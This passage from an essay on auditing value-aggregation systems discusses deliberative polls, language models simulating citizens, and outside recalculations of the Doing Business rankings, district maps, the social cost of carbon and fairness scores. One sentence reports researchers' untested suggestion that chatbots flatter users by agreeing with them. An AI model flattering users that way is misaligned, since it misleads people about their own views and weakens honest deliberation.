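Most of the change in opinion had disappeared by then, and the rest seemed to disappear once the researchers allowed for changes in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this doesn't undermine the exercise, because a public consultation should record what people think while the arguments are fresh, before memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news sources. A year after the weekend, participants did still differ from the control group in how they intended to vote.

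The builders of a value-aggregation system therefore have to choose whether to extrapolate people to the views they held on the Sunday afternoon, when they knew most, or to those they held the following July, after ordinary life had resumed. A single number for distance would hide this choice. Arguably, the Sunday views are better informed and the July views are closer to what people stably want. On immigration, the two differ by more than two-thirds of the original shift.

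After the weekend, participants were more sympathetic to immigrants and international agreements but warier of expensive economic programmes. Builders who shared that mixture of views would have a reason to favour a few days' deliberation over none. The published comparisons are mostly between parties, so they don't establish whether participants moved towards the views of the best educated. An auditor would want to check this against the views the best educated held before the event, because they may change their minds too.

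### Reading, talking and chatting to a machine

The weekend combined several treatments, which may have different effects. Fishkin and colleagues say that when earlier deliberative polls separated them, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. That is hard to reconcile with the opinion shifts in the simulated informed electorate, which come from changing knowledge alone. Either the survey method exaggerates how much facts change opinions, or a briefing pack gives people much less knowledge than years of following politics.

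Yudkowsky defines extrapolation to include knowing more, thinking more and growing up further together. If these have separate effects, builders have to set an amount for each, and two teams could both claim to extrapolate a "short distance" while changing people's opinions in different ways.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, asked 4,088 Americans about policy proposals before and after a conversation with one of six language models. The study covered 65 proposals that earlier deliberative polls had also tested. A randomly chosen quarter of the participants talked about travel instead. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and people's ratings changed by roughly one point on a ten-point scale.

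Across the proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. The travel conversations showed no such pattern, so the discussion of policy seems to have caused it. But the average gap between Democrats and Republicans, which had narrowed by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls, was practically unchanged after the chatbot conversations (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may flatter users by agreeing with them, which a group of political opponents is less likely to do, but they didn't test this explanation.

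How far people agree after reflection therefore depends partly on whom they reflect with. Under a system like CEV, which acts only where people strongly agree, builders could change how often the system acts by choosing whether to simulate mixed groups or private study.

### Language models as simulated citizens

Builders who want to know how opinions would change after more than a weekend of deliberation will have to simulate people. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can do this for shorter deliberation, where the simulated opinions can be checked against those of real people.

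Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, gave five language models the demographic profiles of the 526 people in Dallas. The models answered questions in the role of each person, read balanced briefings, and answered again. On five questions about the opposing party, the real participants became less hostile by 0.21 points out of ten. GPT-5.1's simulated people became 0.50 points more hostile. Three other models shifted in the same direction as the real participants but five to seven times as far, and DeepSeek V3's answers barely changed.

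The comparison isn't quite fair, because the real participants had also spent a weekend talking to their opponents. If reading alone changes people little, DeepSeek V3 may have been more accurate than it appears. But the result of another test is harder to defend. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the policy briefings with articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess, the simulated voters' hostility fell by 0.75 points in both models they tested. That was more than three times the drop among the real participants after their weekend of political discussion.

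Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, followed opinion through several stages. In 2017, a panel of South Koreans deliberated over whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built 498 simulated citizens from the records of real people who had answered the poll's first survey, from which the organizers drew the panel. They chose records that matched the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age, and ran the simulation on six models, including some from the GPT-6 family. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who took a side:

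| | Start | After reading | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| Six models, lowest to highest | 28.7–89.0 | 34.0–63.3 | 30.6–49.1 |

The real panel's view shifted a little with information and then levelled off. These percentages omit undecided people, so they can't show how those people made up their minds. Every model ended with a majority on the wrong side. Four of the six models also changed direction between reading and debating, so an auditor comparing only the start and the finish would have missed part of the movement.

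Over the simulation, the models' results went from 60 points apart to within 19 points of one another, but they converged on a majority position that the real panel had rejected. An auditor who reran an extrapolation with several models might therefore mistake such agreement for evidence that more reflection leads to a reliable answer.

The results of the simulated debates also depended little on the exchange between citizens. When the simulated citizens saw only their own earlier statements, their final results were within nine points of those from the debates. Reminding them of their original position had a larger effect. With that instruction in the prompt, five of the six models switched to a majority for resuming construction, mostly because the simulated citizens kept to the side they had been assigned. Builders could easily treat the reminder as a harmless detail of the prompt.

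Language models also do badly at reproducing differences between groups. In a separate test, Jang and colleagues compared 640 simulated Koreans with national surveys. In 110 comparisons between demographic groups, the main model got the direction of the difference right 49 times and wrong 51 times, with 10 ties. A simulation with errors like these could favour a group by accident, so an auditor couldn't use it to find out which groups further reflection would favour.

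Errors may also build up over successive rounds of a simulation. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read comments from an online debating forum and tailored language-model agents simulated each person's change of mind. Accuracy depended heavily on giving the agent the right starting belief. In a longer simulation, each round's output becomes the next round's starting belief, so a small early error can lead to what the researchers call simulation drift, where the agents no longer respond as people would.

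Auditors can at least require a system to reproduce the results of real deliberations before anyone trusts it with longer ones, and to report its results at several points along the way. If it can't reproduce how opinions change over a weekend, there is no reason to trust its results for a century. Even a system that passes this test might still go wrong over longer periods, and there would be no real participants to compare its results against.

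### Whether an informed person has one point of view

Even a perfect simulation might not produce a single answer for each person. The philosopher David Sobel criticized theories that define what is good for someone as what they would want if they were fully informed. A fully informed person would need to know from the inside what many different lives are like, and there may be no single standpoint from which anyone could appreciate them all.

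A woman might be deciding whether to stay in a secluded religious village. For those who love that life, part of the experience is never having seriously wanted another. Once she has lived in a city, she can't fully recover that experience, and if she tries the city first, she may never have it. The simulation could erase her memory between the two lives, but then neither version of her could compare them. It could restore both sets of memories at the end, but her verdict might depend on which life came last or which memories were more vivid.

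One reply is to use many standpoints instead of one. A system could simulate many versions of the woman, starting from different ages and following different paths, and let them vote and bargain in a parliament. If nearly all of them agreed that she should be free to leave, the system could act on that without deciding which version was the real one. Sobel's objection would then matter only where the versions disagreed.

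This reply works well for wishes that a person would keep on almost any path, but it creates a second aggregation problem within each person. Somebody has to choose which versions of the person are included in the parliament, how much each counts and what happens if they deadlock. The woman's parliament may favour the city if six of ten simulated paths pass through a university, but it may favour the village if three do.

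## Outside audits of public indexes, district maps and cost estimates

Outsiders have recomputed official results that depend on weights, scales and who counts: country rankings, electoral maps, the estimated cost of carbon emissions and the fairness scores of prediction software. But nobody outside a laboratory has audited a system that combines people's values.

### Chile in the Doing Business ranking

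From the early 2000s until 2021, the World Bank's Doing Business index ranked countries on how easy their regulations made it to run a company. It combined measures such as the time a firm needs to get a building permit, the cost of registering property and the tax rate. Governments cared about the result. According to the Center for Global Development's *The Data Manipulation Scandal*, Rwanda set up a unit to raise its score, and the Bank used the index to set conditions or targets for $15 billion in loans.

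According to the Centre for Financial Accountability, an Indian group that monitors development banks, Chile's published rank varied from 25th to 57th. It tended to fall when the socialist Michelle Bachelet was president. In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, told the *Wall Street Journal* that changes in method had caused much of this, and he apologized to Chile. Within days he withdrew any suggestion of political bias, but he also posted a recalculation that anyone could run.

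Romer, in *Doing Business*, decided in advance to use every variable available in all five reports from 2014 to 2018, and no others. On this fixed measure, Chile fell 5 places between 2013 and 2017, compared with more than 20 in the published ranking. Romer warned against reading much into small movements. Between the last two reports, when the World Bank kept its own method fixed, Chile rose under the Bank's method and fell under his.

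In *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, Sandefur and Wadhwa recomputed the rankings back to 2006, holding the method and the list of countries constant. They had to copy the older published rankings from PDFs because the Bank had removed them from its historical data. Chile's large swings came mostly from changes in method, though the gap between published and recomputed ranks was much smaller for most other countries. India's celebrated rise under Narendra Modi was also only modest when they held the method as constant as they could.

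The Bank's defenders had reasonable answers. Shanta Devarajan, a senior official, replied on the Center for Global Development's website that the Bank had broadened its indicators on the advice of an outside review, and that it discouraged comparing ranks across years. Augusto Lopez-Claros, who had run the index, pointed out in a letter quoted in Mother Jones' *Lopez-Claros Replies to Charges of Gaming World Bank Rankings* (2018) that Chile had made only two reforms in four years, while Mexico had made eight and Colombia six. This difference explains part of Chile's fall. But a fixed measure also reflects other countries' reforms, at least on the variables it keeps, so Romer's five places already include some of this effect.

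The Bank then opened its files to two outside auditors. Morck and Shou (2018), in *On the Integrity of the "Ease of Doing Business" Indicators*, traced unpublished survey responses for Chile and 12 other economies through to the scores in the 2015, 2016 and 2017 reports. They found no sign that staff had altered anything. They also measured what each change of method did to Chile's scores, which run from 0 (worst practice) to 100 (best practice). These are some of the changes:

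| Score affected | Report | Change for Chile | Change for the average economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting credit | 2015 | −18.8 | −11.9 |
| Resolving insolvency | 2015 | +15.5 | +4.2 |
| Paying taxes | 2017 | −6.5 | −2.5 |
| Overall | 2015 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| Overall | 2016 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Overall | 2017 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

Eight of the 11 changes lowered Chile's score, but most of them lowered everyone else's too. Compared with the average economy, Chile never lost more than 0.4 points overall in a single year.

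It isn't obvious how to reconcile this with Romer's result. Part of the explanation is that an economy's rank depends on its close rivals rather than on the average economy, so a small drop in score can lower it several places where scores are close together. In a later case described below, nearly one point made a difference of seven places. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Romer's version also omits the topic of trade across borders and some newer components of other topics, and it uses a different scale.

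The choice of scale mattered a good deal. Romer set 0 and 100 at the worst and best values in the data. The Bank chose its own endpoints and often put 0 at the 95th percentile, so that a few terrible performers couldn't stretch the scale and squeeze the differences among the rest, as the dreadful option C did earlier to the difference between A and B. When Morck and Shou put the Bank's endpoints into Romer's calculation, the standard deviation of the overall scores rose from 8.9 to 11.1, most of the way to the published 12.1.

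Morck and Shou also found an unstated weight. For most topics, the Bank scored each component from 0 to 100 and averaged the scores. For credit, it added a 12-point checklist on legal rights to an 8-point checklist on credit information, which gave legal rights one and a half times the weight of credit information. Staff offered a justification for this, as they did for every change of method the auditors asked about.

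### Trying methods until one works

In 2020 staff reported irregularities in other editions of the index, and the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, reconstructed what happened in October 2017, when the 2018 report was ready for the printer and China had dropped from 78th to 85th. The Bank was asking its member governments for more capital at the time, and Chinese officials had complained about their ranking. By the investigators' account:

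1. Aides to the Bank's president asked for a simulation in which China's data included Hong Kong's. China would have ranked 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons.
2. Staff considered counting only the better-scoring of Beijing and Shanghai, instead of a weighted average of the two. This would have raised other countries as well.
3. A small group looked for data points on which there was some "reasonable question" and which they could change without disturbing other countries. They changed three. China's score rose by nearly a point, and the report put it 78th, exactly where it had been the year before.

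One of the three changes was to the score for a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, so the group could defend a higher score, and no other country had the same law. Georgieva denied the account and said she had only asked staff to check the data. Two internal reviews had already concluded that the changes were improper.

Yudkowsky would have allowed the builders of a CEV system about three tries, and three were enough here. The first two changed general rules about which data to include and how to weight them. The group gave up on the second because a general rule helps everyone who fits it. That provides some protection against abuse, but not reliably. For the 2020 report, a director brought forward a new way of scoring the protection of minority investors after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The rule applied to every country, and the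 director maintained that it made the report more accurate.

Morck and Shou could not have caught the China changes, because their audit stopped at the 2017 report. The investigators did not reopen the question of Chile, where published data were enough to show that the method was driving the country's rank. They needed their five million documents and more than three dozen interviews because only emails and witnesses could show that someone had tried out methods to get a desired result.

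The Bank discontinued the index in September 2021. Machen and colleagues had recommended that the Bank consider giving outside researchers the underlying data for any future reports.

### A routine audit with rank intervals

The Global Innovation Index goes through an audit every year before anyone outside sees the ranking. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes the index, and WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026) is the latest edition. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre carries out the audits at the invitation of the index's developers. For the 2025 edition, Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*, examined 139 economies scored on 78 indicators, which the index groups into seven "pillars". They recalculated the ranking 5,000 times. Each run combined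 a random choice of:

- weights for the pillars, between 10% and 30% for each of the five that measure inputs to innovation and between 40% and 60% for each of the two that measure outputs;
- a treatment of missing data, either ignoring the gaps or estimating the missing values by one of two methods;
- a formula, either the ordinary average or the geometric mean, which rewards economies with balanced scores. (These are the power means with p = 1 and p = 0.)

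For each economy, the auditors reported the range containing the central 90% of its simulated ranks. Every published rank fell inside its range. For 85 of the 139 economies the range was less than 10 places wide, and 73% of economies ranked within three places of their median. Seven had ranges wider than 20 places:

| Economy | Published rank | Width of the 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | 62 | 21 |
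| Seychelles | 75 | 29 |
| Botswana | 87 | 24 |
| Brunei | 88 | 33 |
| Ghana | 101 | 21 |
| Madagascar | 120 | 26 |
| Malawi | 125 | 23 |

Up to 2016, more than 40 economies had ranges this wide. WIPO then took the auditors' advice and admitted only economies with at least 66% of the data for both inputs and outputs. The audits therefore led to a better index, although the new rule works by leaving out the countries that the index can't measure well.

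The auditors call these ranges confidence intervals, but they show only how a rank changes with the settings the auditors chose to vary. The auditors list the choice of indicators, the scale and the treatment of outliers among the assumptions that affect the ranking, but they varied none of these in the 5,000 runs. In the Doing Business case, the choice of indicators and the scale mattered most.

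In the 2025 edition, WIPO added a good candidate for such a test, an indicator for the "youth demographic dividend". It favours African countries with young populations and has a correlation of −0.76 with the overall index. The auditors recommended using it as background information instead of counting it in the score. Readers would benefit from seeing each country's rank with and without the indicator.

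The two organizations also work together more closely than the word "audit" suggests. The developers adjust the index in response to the auditors' suggestions before calculating the final ranking, and the auditors now check some rules that they themselves recommended. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it would be a weak safeguard if both organizations shared an interest in the result.

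The auditors also score each economy with the pillar weights that suit it best. If an economy still does badly, the choice of weights isn't the reason. This method would carry over well to value aggregation. An auditor could do the same for each group of people that a system affects, to find out which groups lose under every defensible weighting and which lose only under the one the builders picked.

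### District maps

Unlike an index, which has a published method that an auditor can vary, a map of electoral districts may come with no method at all. American states redraw their congressional districts after every census, and the party in charge can gain seats by choosing where to put the boundaries. A lopsided result doesn't prove that a map was rigged, because a party whose supporters are concentrated in cities can lose seats even under a map drawn without partisan intent.

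Experts get round this by comparing the map with others that the state could have drawn:

1. Write down the legal requirements, such as equal population, connected districts, reasonably compact shapes and few split counties.
2. Have a computer draw thousands of maps that meet them, without using any information about parties.
3. Add up the votes from a past election within each map's districts, and count the seats each party would have won.
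4. See where the official map falls. If it favours its authors more than nearly all the others do, it is an outlier.

The best-known test of this kind concerned North Carolina, where Republicans won 10 of the 13 seats in 2016 with about 53% of the vote. Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan summarized the evidence in her dissent in *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019). One expert drew 3,000 maps using the legislature's own criteria except partisan advantage. All of them would have given Democrats at least one more seat than the official map did, and 77% would have given them three or four more. Another expert drew 24,518 maps, and more than 99% of those would also have given Democrats at least one more seat.

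The experts needed only census figures, the map and election results for small areas, all of which were public. They didn't need the legislature's software or its emails. (Intent was hardly in doubt, since the legislature's written criteria included keeping the existing partisan balance.)

Despite the evidence, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that federal courts can't decide claims of partisan gerrymandering. A state court blocked the map a few months later, and Republicans won 8 of the 13 seats under the replacement map in 2020.

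Supreme Court justices disagreed about where the rules for the alternative maps should come from. Kagan wanted to use the state's own criteria, so that judges wouldn't have to invent a standard of fairness. Chief Justice John Roberts objected that the limit on partisan advantage shouldn't depend on criteria that the gerrymanderers themselves supply. He had a point, because if a legislature adopts a rule that happens to help its side, such as a strict ban on splitting cities, every simulated map will obey the rule and the official map will look ordinary. Builders could make their parameter choices look ordinary in the same way if they set the reasonable range themselves.

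When experts write the rules for drawing simulated maps, the results still depend on the choices behind those rules. Alabama relied on simulated maps to defend its districts in *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), a case about race and districting, and Chief Justice Roberts criticized them for leaving out some of the state's own guidelines, such as keeping communities of interest together. He also noted that the number of possible maps is at least in the trillion trillions, so any set a computer draws is a tiny sample determined by the drawing rules.

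Auditors can repeat the test under rival rules. In a 2018 case in Pennsylvania, the political scientist Jowei Chen drew 500 maps that ignored where sitting members of Congress lived and another 500 that protected most of them. Republicans held 13 of the state's 18 seats under the enacted map, and none of the 1,000 maps gave them that many. Protecting incumbents, the obvious innocent explanation for the enacted map's odd shapes, therefore couldn't account for the result. The state's supreme court threw out the enacted map and imposed a new one.

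### The social cost of carbon

With maps, the dispute is about which alternatives to allow. With the social cost of carbon, everyone can see the alternatives, and they are openly ethical. The figure is the value in money of all the harm that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide will do, over centuries and across the world. Governments use it to decide whether a rule that cuts emissions is worth its cost. In simplified form,

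social cost = sum over all years t and countries i of (w_i × damage_i,t) / (1 + r)^t

where w_i is the weight on harm in country i and r is the discount rate. Counting damage only inside one's own borders means setting every other w_i to zero. The United States did this for a few years from 2017, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2020 that the resulting figures were about seven times lower than the earlier global ones.

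The discount rate determines how much future people count. A harm worth $1,000 a hundred years from now has a present value of $226 at a rate of 1.5%, $138 at 2%, $52 at 3% and $8 at 5%. The published estimates for a tonne emitted in 2020 vary accordingly:

| Source | 5% | 3% | 2.5% | 2% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US interagency group (2021) | $14 | $51 | $76 | – | – |
| Rennert and colleagues (2022) | – | $80 | $118 | $185 | $308 |
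| US Environmental Protection Agency (2023) | – | – | $120 | $190 | $340 |

In *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO2*, Rennert and colleagues, as outsiders, rebuilt the government's calculation with newer science and released the model as open-source software. Their preferred figure of $185 was 3.6 times the government's $51. At the government's own discount rate of 3%, their model gives $80, so newer evidence accounts for $29 of the increase and the lower discount rate for the other $105. The split would differ if the two changes were made in the opposite order, because they interact. The Environmental Protection Agency then adopted a central figure of $190, using their model as one of three. In January 2025 a new administration disbanded the interagency group and withdrew its estimates.

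Economists often build the discount rate from parts:

r = ρ + η × g

Here g is the growth rate of income per person, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. A positive η × g discounts future money because people will be richer and need it less. A positive ρ discounts people's welfare merely because they live later. In 2020, the German Environment Agency put the cost of a tonne of CO2 at €195 if ρ was 1% and €680 if ρ was zero, which treats generations equally.

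If a dollar matters less to rich people in the future, it should also matter less to rich people now. The same η therefore gives a weight for each country:

w_i = (reference income / income in country i)^η

If η is 1 and one country is ten times as rich as another, a dollar of harm in the poorer country counts ten times as much. If η is 1.4, the value American budget officials recommended in 2023, it counts about 25 times as much. Here the analyst sets the weights explicitly, whereas researchers had to infer similar weights in the Mexican aid programme from a ranking.

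The reference income looks like a technicality, since it has no effect on how much one country counts relative to another. But it changes the headline figure enormously. Suppose a tonne does $10 of harm in a country with an income of $60,000 per person and $5 of harm in a country with an income of $6,000, and that η is 1:

| Reference income | Weighted harm in the rich country | Weighted harm in the poor country | Social cost |
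|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | $10 | $5 | $15 |
| $60,000 | $10 | $50 | $60 |
| $30,000 | $5 | $25 | $30 |
| $6,000 | $1 | $5 | $6 |

With real data the spread is wider. Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol found in *Equity Weighting and the Marginal Damage Costs of Climate Change* (2009) that their estimates differed by two orders of magnitude depending on which region's income they used as the reference.

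The choice of reference income should not affect a decision if the analyst weights costs in the same way as harms. Suppose it costs the rich country $20 to avoid the tonne. With the rich country's income as the reference, the cost is $20 and the benefit $60. With the poor country's, they are $2 and $6. The benefit is three times the cost in both cases. The choice does matter when someone compares a weighted social cost from one report with an ordinary, unweighted bill. The $20 cut then seems worthwhile if the benefit is listed as $60, but not if it is listed as $6. An official could get whichever answer they wanted by changing only the reference income, with the same η, discount rate and climate science.

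### One model and many fairness scores

In the audits described so far, outsiders changed how a result was calculated. The measure they use to judge the result also depends on choices. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) demonstrated this in *One Model Many Scores* with software that predicts whether Americans on low incomes have public health insurance. No agency had published an official result for them to check. They built the models themselves from public census data, with nine design choices that together allow 61,440 combinations.

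They measured fairness between racial groups with a standard metric, the equalized odds difference. It compares how often the model correctly identifies people who are covered and how often it wrongly labels others as covered. The score is the larger of the two gaps between groups, so 0 is perfectly fair and 1 is as unfair as possible.

Simson and colleagues then kept the models fixed and varied only the evaluation. An evaluator could compare each racial group separately or combine all minorities into one group. They could keep or drop small groups that the developers had left out of the training data. They could also test the model on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles or everyone except non-citizens. Together, these choices give up to 28 ways to score a single model. Simson and colleagues report that such choices can produce vastly different scores for the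 same model, so a dishonest developer could make a discriminatory model look fair by choosing a favorable test.

For example, suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of covered people in the majority, 60% in one minority and 96% in another. Suppose also that the minorities have equal numbers of covered people and that all three groups have the same false alarm rate. Comparing the three groups separately gives a gap of 0.36. Combining the minorities averages their rates to 78% and shrinks the gap to 0.02, although the model still misses 40% of covered people in the first minority.

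Builder advantage has the same weakness. It compares the builders with the average of everybody else, so a group that the system treats terribly can go unnoticed if another group does well. Simson and colleagues suggest reporting the scores for all the evaluation choices together, and they released their code so others can do this for their own models.

### Published data and a rule that others could rerun

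All these researchers had accessible data and a rule they could rerun. Romer needed the Bank's website and free software, and the map experts needed election returns. Rennert and colleagues could replace the government's model because the government had published its assumptions.

These audits could go only as far as the published data allowed. Outside researchers never saw the individual survey responses behind Doing Business, and Morck and Shou could read them only because the Bank let them. If a value-aggregation system announced its decision but kept people's extrapolated values private, an outsider would have less to work from than Romer had, because there would be no table of indicators to hold fixed.
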